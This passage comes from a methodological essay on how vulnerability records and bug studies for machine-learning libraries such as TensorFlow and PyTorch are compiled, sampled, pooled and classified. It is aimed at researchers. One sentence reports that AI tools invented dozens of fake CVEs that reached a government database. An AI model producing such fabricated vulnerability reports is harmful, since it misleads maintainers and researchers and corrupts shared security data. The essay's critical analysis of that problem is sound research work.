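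MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, is one authority of last resort. People who find a flaw sometimes obtain an identifier from MITRE and pass it to the supplier before making the flaw public. MITRE can also assign an identifier within another authority's scope if that authority refuses to and someone validly disputes the refusal. Suppliers can dispute records too, and do so more often after publication than before, so a record may be in the catalogue for some time before the supplier objects.

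The rules leave room for judgement, and assigning bodies publish their own criteria. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which covers software related to the Erlang programming language, excludes functions marked as internal from a product's supported security boundary. Under such a rule, a crash caused by a public function would count as a vulnerability, but one that requires calling an internal function directly might not.

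The PyTorch records show the effect of these arrangements. In March 2026, the VulDB user ez-lbz reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (2026) that `torch.export.load` could silently fall back on unrestricted pickle loading. The report was based on a proposed code change in PyTorch's repository, and VulDB processed the submission two weeks later. PyTorch's policy does not cover loading untrusted models, but ez-lbz complained that users of this function had no setting to enforce safe loading. PyTorch's developers and an outside authority could reasonably disagree about whether this is a vulnerability.

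Other records are harder to defend. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper locking in PyTorch* (2026) describes CVE-2025-63396, in which a program can crash or hang if its developer leaves out the call that stops PyTorch's profiler, a tool for measuring a program's speed. The bulletin lists this as a denial of service by a local user, but the person who makes the mistake is normally the one whose program hangs. Several other CVE records for PyTorch versions before 2.7.0 report only wrong or inconsistent results, such as incorrect output from a bit-shifting function that receives an out-of-range value. These resemble the precision errors in the data of Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, so a CVE record does not always mean that someone applied a stricter test.

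### How disclosures have changed since 2023

TensorFlow had 164 CVE records in 2022 and another batch in March 2023, but it has published few vulnerabilities since. In a typical example listed on stack.watch, CVE-2023-25661, an invalid input to a three-dimensional convolution function fails a `CHECK` and crashes the model. The current policy could explain the drop, since many of the earlier advisories describe crashes from illegal arguments. So could a loss of interest at Baidu and Qihoo 360, whose researchers had reported most of the 2021 flaws.

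stack.watch lists one PyTorch vulnerability for 2022, none for 2023, three for 2024, sixteen for 2025 and two for 2026 up to mid-May. The increase came after PyTorch had begun to publish exclusions, so a looser project policy cannot explain it. Some of the new records came through VulDB. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-192* (2025) describes memory corruption in a PyTorch function and refers to a VulDB entry and a GitHub issue. The description includes the word "critical", although an attacker would need local access to the machine. Debian, which distributes PyTorch, lists this flaw and several other PyTorch CVEs without issuing its own security advisories for them.

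The number of PyTorch vulnerabilities depends on who compiles the list. The yearly figures from stack.watch add up to 22, whereas Corgea, a security company, listed 45 advisories for PyTorch's Python package by June 2026. Corgea's total includes CVE-2024-7804, a supposed flaw in how PyTorch loads data. The list still gives it a severity score of 9.8, although the entry's title marks the advisory as withdrawn.

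Counting database entries by publication date can also make old flaws look like new vulnerabilities. OSV's *`CHECK`-failures in `TensorByteSize` in Tensorflow* (2026) was published in July 2026, but TensorFlow disclosed the flaw in 2022. The flaw would no longer count as a vulnerability under TensorFlow's policy, because an attacker would have to alter a saved model to cause the crash.

By 2025, new vulnerability records were appearing faster for PyTorch than for TensorFlow. This followed changes in who was reporting flaws and which reports the projects and outside authorities accepted, so the trends in the two projects' records are not good evidence that TensorFlow has become safer or PyTorch more dangerous.

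### Changes at NVD

NVD once offered researchers some uniformity, because NIST aimed to analyse every CVE record, whoever had written it. A backlog began to build in early 2024. In 2025 NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. It now prioritises some records, including those for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It also used to reanalyse every record that changed after its first analysis, but now does so only if it learns of a change that materially affects its data.

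More weakness types and severity scores for machine-learning libraries will therefore come from whoever assigned the identifier. NIST's weakness type fit the QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw much better than GitHub's did. A researcher studying a similar flaw today might have only the less accurate label.

More changes may follow. In August 2026 NIST asked the public 30 questions about rebuilding NVD with more automation and AI, and accepted answers until 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, published a plan for better records that covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical, partly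 because the plan does not resolve how records identify software. That problem affects studies that find records by searching for a library's name.

The number of CVE records makes it harder to decide which bugs are vulnerabilities. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Some records describe flaws that don't exist. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository, and that they had still reached the US government's database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

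### Official records as ground truth

Researchers often treat CVE records as ground truth, or the correct answers, when they evaluate a tool or a labelling method. A CVE identifier is useful evidence because it shows that an authorised body accepted a report, but the standard of acceptance differs between bodies and over time.

CVE records can omit real vulnerabilities and include ordinary bugs. Suppose a team tests a bug-finding tool on PyTorch code from 2021 and counts every warning without a matching CVE as a false alarm. With so few CVEs on record, nearly every real vulnerability the tool found would lower its measured precision. If the team used the 2025 records instead, it might penalise the tool for not flagging a missing call to stop the profiler.

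TensorFlow's vulnerability records up to early 2023 include many crashes that its developers would no longer count as vulnerabilities. A classifier that learned the old rule from these records could score badly on newer ones even if it still recognised the same coding mistakes.

Researchers can limit these errors by keeping more information about each record. The most useful items are the body that assigned the identifier, the original disclosure date, whether the supplier agreed, and whether anyone later disputed or withdrew the record. Researchers should keep weakness types from NIST and from the assigning body in separate columns. They should also save a dated copy of the database, because a record's labels and status can change.

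If a team drops every record that NIST has not analysed, its sample will reflect NIST's priorities, and the resulting shares will not describe the library's vulnerabilities as a whole.

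## Sampling and selection: whose bugs are counted

In a typical study, researchers choose which projects to search, keep only certain kinds of record, drop those that NIST has not analysed, and sometimes read only part of what remains. Reading only part of the list introduces random error, which a formula can estimate. The other steps introduce bias, which the formula does not cover and which usually matters more in studies of machine-learning bugs.

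### Random error

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, labelled 100 security advisories that they had drawn at random from a list of 260, and put 44 of them in a category called Supply Chain. A different random 100 would probably have produced a slightly different count. The margin of error estimates how far such counts tend to fall from the true share in the whole list:

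margin = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

Here *p* is the share in the sample, *n* the number of records in the sample and *N* the number on the list. For the usual 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. The last factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the margin as the sample covers more of the list, and it reaches zero when the researchers read every record. For the 44%, the steps are:

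√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100) = 0.0496

√((260 − 100) ÷ (260 − 1)) = 0.786

1.96 × 0.0496 × 0.786 = 0.076

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share among the 260 advisories probably lies between 36% and 52%. Without the correction, the margin would be nearly 10 points.

In the same sample, 20% of the advisories fell under Excessive Agency (a model has more power to act than it should) and 18% under Prompt Injection (someone's input steers the model against its operator's wishes). The difference is only two advisories, and each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the sample can't show which category is more common in the list.

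Researchers who mine software repositories typically aim for 95% confidence and a margin of 5 points, according to *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025). Turning the formula round, and assuming the least favourable share of 50%, gives the number of records they need:

n = 384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ N)

This gives a required sample of about 155 records for a list of 260, and about 360 for the 5,609 candidate commits in the seven-library study. The second list is more than twenty times as long, but the required sample is only a little over twice as large.

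A random draw can also be lopsided. Of the 260 advisories, 226 concerned packages whose main purpose involves language models and 34 concerned borderline packages. A sample in the same proportions would have had 87 and 13, but the draw had 92 and 8, which is unusual but can happen by chance. Drawing from each group separately, in proportion to its size, would have prevented this.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues labelled all 683 records they had accepted, so there is no sampling error in the share of those records they placed in the Memory category, 33.1%. The figure still depends on whether the labels are right and how the 683 records were selected.

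### From the list to the population

The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw their sample. The population is everything they want to draw conclusions about, such as all vulnerabilities in software built on language models. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Statistics can support generalising from a sample to its frame, but generalising from the frame to the population requires an argument about what the frame leaves out.

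The margin of 8 points therefore doesn't account for how Shifat and colleagues compiled the list of 260 advisories. They searched a year of GitHub advisories for keywords, including product names such as LangChain, Ollama and vLLM, and then removed those that affected unrelated packages. An advisory for one of these products would almost certainly match, but one for a little-known tool might never mention a language model and so be missed. Reading all 260 would have reduced the margin to zero but would not have fixed this problem.

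Baltes and Ralph (2020) point out in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* that no sample size can overcome bias in the sampling frame. To see how software engineering researchers choose what to study, they drew a random sample of 120 papers from the 1,830 that four leading journals and conferences published between 2014 and 2019, with equal numbers from each outlet and year, and classified 204 selection steps in those papers.

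In 149 of these steps (73%), the researchers applied their own criteria, such as a project's popularity. In 23 (11%), they took whatever was easy to obtain. Only 17 steps involved random selection, and in 11 of those the researchers drew from a list they had already assembled by other means. The sample of 100 advisories was drawn the same way. For 49 steps, Baltes and Ralph could not tell where the sample came from.

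The most common defence, in 29 papers, was that the material was "real". This is a weak argument, since every bug in TensorFlow's history is real, yet together they may look nothing like the bugs in another library.

### Popular, repaired and answered

Most studies of machine-learning bugs begin with popular projects. Lai and colleagues chose the five deep-learning frameworks with the most GitHub stars. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covered the five libraries discussed most on Stack Overflow. Popular projects have more users to report bugs and more developers to fix them, and they often matter most to readers. But a study of them alone can't show whether the same mistakes dominate in small projects.

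Researchers can measure the effect of popularity if they stratify their sample by it. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) sampled from 116,211 repositories, most of which have no stars. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have contained about 2,421 repositories without stars and only 95 with ten or more, too few for a good comparison. The study instead took all 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, plus 1,000 from each of three bands with fewer stars.

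This is stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the frame into groups and draw from each. To estimate a figure for the whole population, they correct for the deliberate imbalance by multiplying each group's result by the group's share of the population and adding up the products. Each sampled repository with no stars then stands for roughly ninety others.

A second condition is that the bug must have been fixed. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues began with commits that fixed something, and Lai and colleagues kept only merged changes with an available patch. This condition makes labelling more reliable because a fix shows what was wrong. It also excludes bugs that nobody could fix, bugs that developers declined to fix and recent bugs that are still waiting for a fix.

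This probably makes the remaining bugs look easier than bugs in general. In Lai and colleagues' data, 42% of the repairs changed fewer than 10 lines and another 47% changed between 10 and 99. Adding a missing check on a tensor's shape fits that pattern well. A flaw whose fix requires redesigning a file format and breaking users' saved models may stay open for years and never appear in such a dataset.

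Islam and colleagues applied stricter conditions to forum posts, keeping those that had a tag for one of the five libraries they studied, contained code and had at least six more upvotes than downvotes. This left 2,716 posts. They then read the answers, concentrating on the best accepted one, and counted a post as a bug if that answer corrected the way the asker had used the library. 415 of the posts (15%) met this condition.

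Questions gain votes over time and as more people run into the same problem, so the score rule favours older and more common mistakes. The answer rule favours bugs that a stranger can diagnose from a few lines of code. For example, a mismatch between two layers' dimensions produces an error message, and the question often gets a quick answer. If a model trains without errors but learns badly, the cause may lie in data that the asker never posted, and the question may get no useful answer.

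### Libraries with too few fixes

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues excluded Theano, Keras and Caffe for lacking "sufficient" fixes, but do not say how many would have been sufficient. They dropped Matplotlib, a plotting library, because it did not support the kinds of modelling they wanted to cover. Of the libraries they kept, those with the fewest records were scikit-learn (37), SciPy (42) and mlpack, a C++ machine-learning library (46).

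Lai and colleagues later found 45 vulnerabilities in Keras and 70 in Caffe, about as many as in the small libraries that the earlier study kept. The comparison is inexact because Lai and colleagues searched sixteen months later with different keywords and accepted matches far more readily, as their PyTorch total shows. By the earlier study's stricter standard, Keras and Caffe might have fallen below 37. Still, the later counts make it unlikely that the excluded libraries had almost no vulnerabilities.

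A rule of this kind selects libraries by the quantity the researchers want to study. Every library in the final dataset has a substantial number of recorded fixes, so the dataset can't show how common vulnerabilities are across machine-learning libraries.

### What pooling does

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues pooled all seven libraries to calculate their main shares, 33% for memory errors and 29% for numerical errors. Their counts for individual libraries look different.

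| Library | Records | Memory | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 84 | 14 (17%) | 41 (49%) |
| PyTorch | 75 | 14 (19%) | 27 (36%) |
| TensorFlow | 250 | 51 (20%) | 70 (28%) |
| scikit-learn | 37 | 10 (27%) | 22 (59%) |
| SciPy | 42 | 23 (55%) | 9 (21%) |
| NumPy | 149 | 83 (56%) | 24 (16%) |
| mlpack | 46 | 31 (67%) | 5 (11%) |
| All seven | 683 | 226 (33%) | 198 (29%) |

The memory share is 27% or less in four libraries, where numerical errors lead, and 55% or more in the other three, where memory errors lead by a wide margin. No library is close to the pooled figure of 33%. That figure weights each library by its number of records, so it depends on which libraries the researchers included and how many records they found in each.

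In TensorFlow and PyTorch together, the two libraries most readers probably have in mind, numerical errors account for 97 of 325 records (30%) and memory errors for 65 (20%). The headline figures put these errors in a different order, so they would mislead anyone using them to plan tests for a deep-learning library.

The Memory category also covers different mistakes in different libraries. In NumPy, SciPy and mlpack, 112 of the 137 memory records are leaks. TensorFlow and PyTorch together have 8 leaks, and most of their memory records are null-pointer errors (32) or infinite loops (24). A tool that finds leaks would therefore help NumPy's developers much more than TensorFlow's.

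Baltes and Ralph suggest testing the stability of a result by recalculating it with part of the data left out. Leaving out one library at a time gives memory shares between 27% (without NumPy) and 40% (without TensorFlow). Removing NumPy alone puts numerical errors first, with 174 records against 143.

The 2022 preprint by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues covered five libraries, but not SciPy or mlpack. In the final counts, those five have 184 numerical errors and 172 memory errors. Adding SciPy and mlpack, which are smaller and supply 88 of the 683 records, put memory errors ahead.

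Root causes show the same effect. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues call missing validation of tensor and array properties the most frequent root cause, but their tables list 73 such cases, against 112 of improper memory management and 74 of invalid memory access. The claim holds for TensorFlow and PyTorch, where missing validation accounts for 56 cases and improper memory management for 4. Scikit-learn and SciPy have no cases of missing validation.

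The study justifies combining the libraries by arguing that a varied collection makes the findings apply more widely. Baltes and Ralph call this the breadth argument and explain its limits. A broad sample is unlikely to miss an important group entirely, so it can show which kinds of bug exist. It does not support a point estimate such as 33%, because the groups may be in the wrong proportions.

By a rough calculation, the margin of error around 33% would be about 3.5 points if the 683 records were a simple random sample from a very long list. But records from the same library resemble each other, and the study covers only seven libraries. Treating the libraries as the sampled units raises the margin to about 16 points. Even that is optimistic, because the researchers did not choose the libraries at random.

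Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, faced the same problem with GitHub advisories. Most repositories in their data have one advisory, but TensorFlow has 421 and OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents, has 629. They estimated uncertainty by resampling, treating each repository as a cluster. This kind of method repeatedly draws whole repositories at random, recalculates the result and records how much it varies. The margin of error then takes into account that 421 advisories from one project carry less information than 421 from different projects.

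Sampling the same number of commits from each library does not always give the libraries equal weight. Islam and colleagues drew 100 commits at random for each of their five libraries, from commits with "fix" in the title, and counted every bug in them. The 100 Keras commits contained 348 bugs and the 100 Caffe commits contained 26. Keras accounts for 63% of the 555 bugs from GitHub, so a percentage calculated over all 555 mostly describes Keras.

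### Why counts do not rank safety

A library with more recorded vulnerabilities may simply be larger. Dividing by size seems to correct for this, and Lai and colleagues report the figures needed. TensorFlow has 2,154 records and roughly 2.95 million lines of C, C++ and Python, or 0.73 records per thousand lines. PyTorch has 0.11 and Caffe has 1.05. The table adds two other possible denominators.

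| Framework | Records | Per 1,000 lines of code | Per 1,000 commits | Per 1,000 pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe | 70 | 1.05 | 5.5 | 31 |
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 0.73 | 14.4 | 96 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 0.40 | 17.0 | 41 |
| Keras | 45 | 0.23 | 5.7 | 8 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 3 |

Caffe has the highest density per line, OpenCV the highest per commit, and TensorFlow the highest per pull request. No measure is obviously preferable, and a reader who saw only one column could name the wrong library as the least safe.

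Age and history explain part of Caffe's position. Records accumulate over a project's whole life, but the line count covers only the code present at one moment. Caffe's developers had made about 190 commits for every thousand lines of code present when the researchers measured it, compared with 51 for TensorFlow and 69 for PyTorch. Many of the recorded flaws may have been in code that developers later removed or rewrote several times.

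PyTorch comes last in all three columns, so the choice of denominator can't explain its low figures. TensorFlow has almost seven times as many records per line, and age can't explain that gap either, because the two frameworks appeared within about a year of each other and have similar numbers of commits.

Scrutiny is a better explanation, since PyTorch's records from those years show nothing like the campaign by Baidu and Qihoo 360. But only 407 of TensorFlow's 2,154 records are official vulnerabilities. If Lai and colleagues kept all 407, TensorFlow still has 0.59 records per thousand lines without them, more than five times PyTorch's figure. Outside reports may have led TensorFlow's developers to look for similar mistakes and fix them without announcing it, but the counts alone don't show how often this happened.

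The search probably contributed as well, because Lai and colleagues had tuned its keywords on TensorFlow's advisories. TensorFlow may also really have more flaws. Separating these explanations would take an experiment, such as running the same testing tool for the same time on matching operations in both libraries. Without one, the densities are better evidence of how flaws were recorded than of how many flaws each library's code contains.

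### How people look for flaws

A flaw reaches a dataset only after several things have happened, and a simple product shows their combined effect:

records of one kind = flaws of that kind × chance that someone finds the flaw × chance that the find leaves a public record × chance that the researchers select that record

Suppose a library contains 100 flaws that crash the program and 100 that silently produce wrong results. If testers find 60 of the crash flaws and 20 of the silent ones, then, other things being equal, crash flaws will make up 75% of the records but only 50% of the flaws in the library.

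The example is invented, but fuzzing works roughly this way. A fuzzer can detect a crash without knowing the correct output. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues likewise say that testers don't need a test oracle, a means of deciding whether an output is correct, for segmentation faults and crashes. But to detect a slightly wrong matrix product, a fuzzer needs a second source for the right answer.

A fuzzing campaign therefore adds many records of a few kinds in a short time. The fifteen divisions by zero in TensorFlow Lite that arrived in one batch in May 2021 look like the result of a systematic search. Among the vulnerabilities that Lai and colleagues classed as specific to deep learning, 19% are divisions by zero, 10% are assertions that an attacker can trigger and 8% are null-pointer errors. These typically stop a program, so they are easy for a fuzzer to detect. They may also be common in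 the code, and it isn't possible to tell from the percentages how much each factor contributes.

Bug bounty programmes pay people to report flaws. Each programme covers particular projects and pays more for some kinds of flaw than for others, so the reports it receives depend partly on what it covers and how much it pays. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included reports from huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, along with public advisories and suppliers' own accounts.

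One study examined vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure, meaning reusable software for training models, running them and connecting them to other tools. It collected 597 records published since January 2024. After merging records that described the same flaw, it had 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects.

The patterns that recurred most across projects have little to do with tensors:

- 16 vulnerabilities in four projects let a user exhaust the resources of a server that runs models.
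- 13 in four projects let someone bypass access controls.
- 11 in seven projects let an attacker make the server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing.
- 9 in five projects involved unsafe loading of saved models.

A reader of only the library studies would expect integer overflows and missing shape checks, while a reader of only Dong and colleagues would expect the problems of ordinary web services. Each expectation is reasonable for the population studied, but "vulnerabilities in AI software" is too vague a name for either population.

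Dong and colleagues also built an AI system, InfraScope, that starts from a known flaw and searches other projects for the same mistake in a different form. In a test with 8 known flaws on 20 repositories, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were correct. Counting a separate case study on OpenClaw, it found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers had acknowledged 11 of these when the paper appeared, and 4 had CVE identifiers.

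This kind of search is useful to defenders, but a system that looks for variants of known flaws will mostly find more flaws of known kinds, and adding these to the databases enlarges categories that were already large. Repetition within one project has a similar effect. Dong and colleagues found more than 17 variants of one mistake, an SQL injection (an attacker's text becomes part of a database command), in separate modules of the LlamaIndex framework. A study could count each variant as a vulnerability or count them all as one repeated mistake.

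### The 2026 surge

AI-driven discovery has greatly increased the number of CVE records. In mid-2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of roughly 66,000 CVEs for the year, more than 46% above the original forecast. Abdullahi reported that the actual total passed 100,000 in mid-November.

Most of the growth came in the second half of the year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs from that period. This implies about 35,000 CVEs in the first half, or just under 6,000 a month. Reaching 100,000 by mid-November would have taken about 14,000 a month from July.

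GitHub's advisories show the same trend. Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026, going back to 2017. GitHub had published 10,492 of them in 2026, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. No single project accounts for the increase, since even OpenClaw supplied only 629.

A simple random sample from that database would now draw about 29% of its records from less than nine months. If the people and systems that search for flaws in 2026 favour different kinds of flaw from those favoured in 2021, each kind's share of the sample will change even if programmers make the same mistakes.

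Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerability people discover and the pace of discovery. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that flaws found with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. A classification of recent records could therefore show a rise in code-execution flaws that comes from better searching.

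Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. This isn't quite the share of 2026's CVEs that attackers exploited, because newly exploited vulnerabilities can include older ones. A closer equivalent is available for the year before. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 1% of that year's CVEs, according to the company's annual report (VulnCheck, 2026).

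Vulnerabilities found with AI tools are exploited at about the same rate as others. VulnCheck attributes the discovery of 1,061 vulnerabilities to such tools and has evidence that 14 of them (1.3%) have been exploited. With so few cases, the rate could easily have been 50% higher by chance, so the data can't show a small difference.

Exploitation has not kept pace with the number of CVEs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a steady total of about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication during the half-year, but the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so those published in autumn 2026 have had little time to appear in these figures.

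Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites Google figures in which exploitations rose by almost 100%. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list in half a year, only 12% more than its half-yearly average for 2025, when it added 884. The two organisations probably count different events or different periods. Both results are compatible with a low share of CVEs being exploited, because the number of CVEs has grown so much.

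If attackers have used 1.4% of official vulnerabilities, a dataset of 683 would contain about ten that they had used. That is too few to show which of five vulnerability types is the most dangerous.

AI now writes some of the repairs too. Segal and colleagues found traces of coding agents behind 469 advisories, most of them from 2026, and 448 had a commit that credited an agent directly. If agents describe security fixes more fully or more uniformly than people do, the same keyword search will match a larger share of recent repairs, and the number of vulnerabilities will seem to rise. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in machine-learning libraries.

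### Drawing and describing a better sample

Baltes and Ralph advise researchers to name the population they want to generalise to, describe every selection step so that others can repeat it, and explain how each step could bias the result. They praise Humbatova and colleagues for explaining how technical limits on data collection affected their sample. However, Lefeuvre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about 37% of papers did not explain how the researchers had selected repositories.

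Segal and colleagues give a good account of how they selected their records. Of 35,774 advisories, they linked 31,343 to a GitHub repository, then removed 117 whose repositories were no longer public. This left 31,226 advisories from 7,647 repositories. Readers can see that the selection removed 13% of the records and can ask whether those records differ from the rest. Lefeuvre and colleagues have built a small programming language for describing such selection steps, which lets a program compare the records before and after each one.

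Studies of machine-learning bugs could apply this advice with little extra work. Researchers should give results for each library before any combined figure and say how they weighted the libraries. They should also report each year separately, so that one period of intense searching does not dominate. Where advisories credit the person who found the flaw, as TensorFlow's do, researchers can calculate each category's share with and without the most active reporters. If a category shrinks sharply without them, its size reflects what those reporters looked for more than how common such flaws are in the code.

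Baltes and Ralph also recommend repeating a study on a different frame. The library datasets of Shiri Harzevili and colleagues and of Lai and colleagues come close to this for TensorFlow and PyTorch, although the two teams used different categories. In the longer term, Baltes and Ralph want researchers to build shared, curated collections. A collection of machine-learning bugs would need to include unpopular libraries and unrepaired bugs, which are the hardest to collect.

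Not every study needs a representative sample. A team that wants to find out what kinds of bug exist can deliberately pick varied and informative cases, and a random sample might even work less well because it would seldom include rare kinds. Problems start when the team publishes counts of those cases as percentages.

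## Building a taxonomy: ready-made lists, open coding and saturation

Researchers need a list of causes before they can report the share of bugs due to each one. They can use an existing list or build one from the records they have collected. The choice affects the results, because a mistake with no category of its own ends up under a similar label or in "Others".

With a ready-made list, researchers can start labelling at once and compare the share of bugs in each category with the shares in other studies that used the list. Thung and colleagues used such a list in 2012, with categories that other researchers had proposed for software defects in general. But a list reflects the software its makers knew. In 2019, Islam and colleagues adapted their bug types from a testing book published in 1984, three decades before Google released TensorFlow.

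Open coding starts from the records instead. The details vary, but it usually goes like this:

1. Two or more researchers read the same record, and each writes a short label in free words for what went wrong.
2. They compare labels, settle differences and agree on one wording for each mistake.
3. They group similar labels into categories, and similar categories into broader ones.
4. They label more records, and add, split or merge categories where the new records don't fit.
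5. They stop at saturation, when further records yield no new categories.

The result is a tree, with the most specific categories as leaves and the broader ones above them as inner categories. In the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, for example, a missing normalisation step (failing to rescale the data before training) is a kind of missing preprocessing, which belongs under training.

### How Humbatova and colleagues chose their records

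Humbatova and colleagues built their categories from the data because they thought deep learning was too young a field for anyone to list its faults in advance. They first searched GitHub for Python files containing "tensorflow", "keras" or "torch". Because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, they split the search by file size and sent 6,000 requests. They dropped projects with fewer than five contributors, fewer than 100 commits, no open issues or few stars and forks, which left 714. One author then removed tutorials, books, code examples and projects that only mentioned a framework, leaving 564.

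For each framework, the researchers took the 100 projects with the most issues and pull requests. These contained 37,000 issues, pull requests and commits that looked like repairs. In a sample of 100 of these records, 97 had nothing to do with deep-learning frameworks. The researchers then extracted 11,986 word stems from the 37,000 records, discarded those that appeared in fewer than ten records, and read the remaining 3,076 to compile a list of 105 deep-learning words. About 9% of the records (3,373) contained at least one word on the list.

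They took Stack Overflow posts with a framework's tag and an accepted answer, and kept the 1,000 most viewed for each framework. This removed nine in ten of the 9,935 TensorFlow posts but only seven of the 1,007 PyTorch posts. To avoid general questions, they also excluded posts with "how", "install" or "build" in the title. This rule would exclude a post titled "How do I stop my loss from becoming NaN?", which describes a fault.

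### Six rounds of labelling

The researchers labelled 1,059 of these records: 477 Stack Overflow posts, 311 commits and 271 issues and pull requests. At least two researchers read each record, and a third joined if they disagreed. For commits, they read the code change as well as the message. Their labelling tool displayed existing labels, which they acknowledge departs from strict open coding. Displaying the labels kept the wording consistent, but it may also have encouraged the researchers to reuse a label when a new one would have fitted better.

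All other records received one of three marks: "false positive" for records that repaired nothing and for bugs inside a framework, "generic" for ordinary programming errors, and "unclear" for deep-learning faults whose cause the person reading the record could not trace. The table lists the relevant faults that remained in each of the six rounds and the new categories they produced.

| Round | Records read | Relevant faults | New inner categories | New leaf categories | New leaves per relevant fault |
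|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 5 | – | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 110 | 16 | – | 11 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 134 | 14 | – | 5 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 126 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 345 | 46 | 3 | 21 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 315 | 48 | 0 | 13 | 0.27 |
| All | 1,059 | 149 | 22 | 65 | 0.44 |

The team started building inner categories only in the fourth round. It stopped after the sixth because that round added no new ones, and described the taxonomy as saturated at that level.

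### What "saturated" meant

The leaves were far from saturation. The last round still produced 13 new leaves from 48 relevant faults, about one for every four. Reading another 48 would probably have revealed several more. The 149 faults fill 65 leaves, an average of 2.3 each, so any single leaf's share of the faults provides very little information.

The inner categories were broad enough to cover most new faults. The top level has only five: Model, Tensors & Inputs, Training, GPU Usage and API. A new kind of training mistake adds a leaf under Training without changing the upper part of the tree. A team that stops sampling when its broad categories stop growing will therefore stop before it has found all the specific kinds of fault.

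A rule of thumb from statistics shows how much a round without new categories can establish. If *n* randomly chosen records contain nothing new, then with 95% confidence

share of all records that belong to unseen categories < 3 ÷ *n* (approximately)

Even if the 48 faults of the sixth round were a random sample, up to about 6% of faults could still belong to a missing inner category. To lower that limit to 1%, a team would need 300 relevant faults in a row without a new category. At the rate these researchers found relevant faults, that means reading more than 2,000 records.

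The limit also applies only to the source from which the records came. Interviews exposed what GitHub and Stack Overflow had missed.

### Twenty interviews and a survey

Humbatova and colleagues interviewed 20 people, half of them researchers and half practitioners. Twelve were the authors' contacts, four were leading answerers on Stack Overflow and four were freelancers. Two authors conducted each interview, which lasted 37 minutes on average. The interviewers began with an open question about problems the person had encountered, then asked specifically about training data, model structure, training settings, loss functions (which measure a model's error) and hardware.

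The transcripts yielded 226 of the 375 faults in the final taxonomy and 27 of its 92 leaves. They also added two inner categories after the team had declared that level saturated. The mix of faults was very different too.

| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow (149) | Interviews (226) | Combined (375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 (14%) | 5 (2%) | 26 (7%) |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 (7%) | 22 (10%) | 33 (9%) |
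| Wrong use of a framework's functions | 10 (7%) | 0 | 10 (3%) |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 (1%) | 15 (7%) | 16 (4%) |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 (6%) | 14 (4%) |

A wrong tensor shape usually produces an error message that someone can paste into a forum, while few people open a GitHub issue because they have too little data. The interviewers also asked directly about training data and model structure, which must have brought up more faults of those kinds. Using both sources is a good way to discover categories, but the combined percentages depend on the number of people interviewed, and the 7% for tensor shapes describes either source poorly.

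To validate the taxonomy, the authors surveyed 21 other developers, 13 of whom were again personal contacts. The survey described 15 categories of problem and asked whether respondents had ever encountered each one. At least half of the respondents said yes for 13 of the 15 categories. The share was highest for problems with training data (95%) and lowest for missing, redundant or wrong layers (24%).

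This is good evidence that the broad categories describe real problems. It doesn't validate the 92 leaves, because the survey asked only about the categories above them. Respondents could also name faults they thought the taxonomy lacked, and they gave seven examples. The authors judged three to be generic coding problems and one to be an effect rather than a cause, and they placed the other three in existing categories. They suggested that respondents had overlooked these categories because the descriptions contained too few examples. The category names may also be hard to apply for anyone who didn't invent them.

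### CWE as a ready-made list

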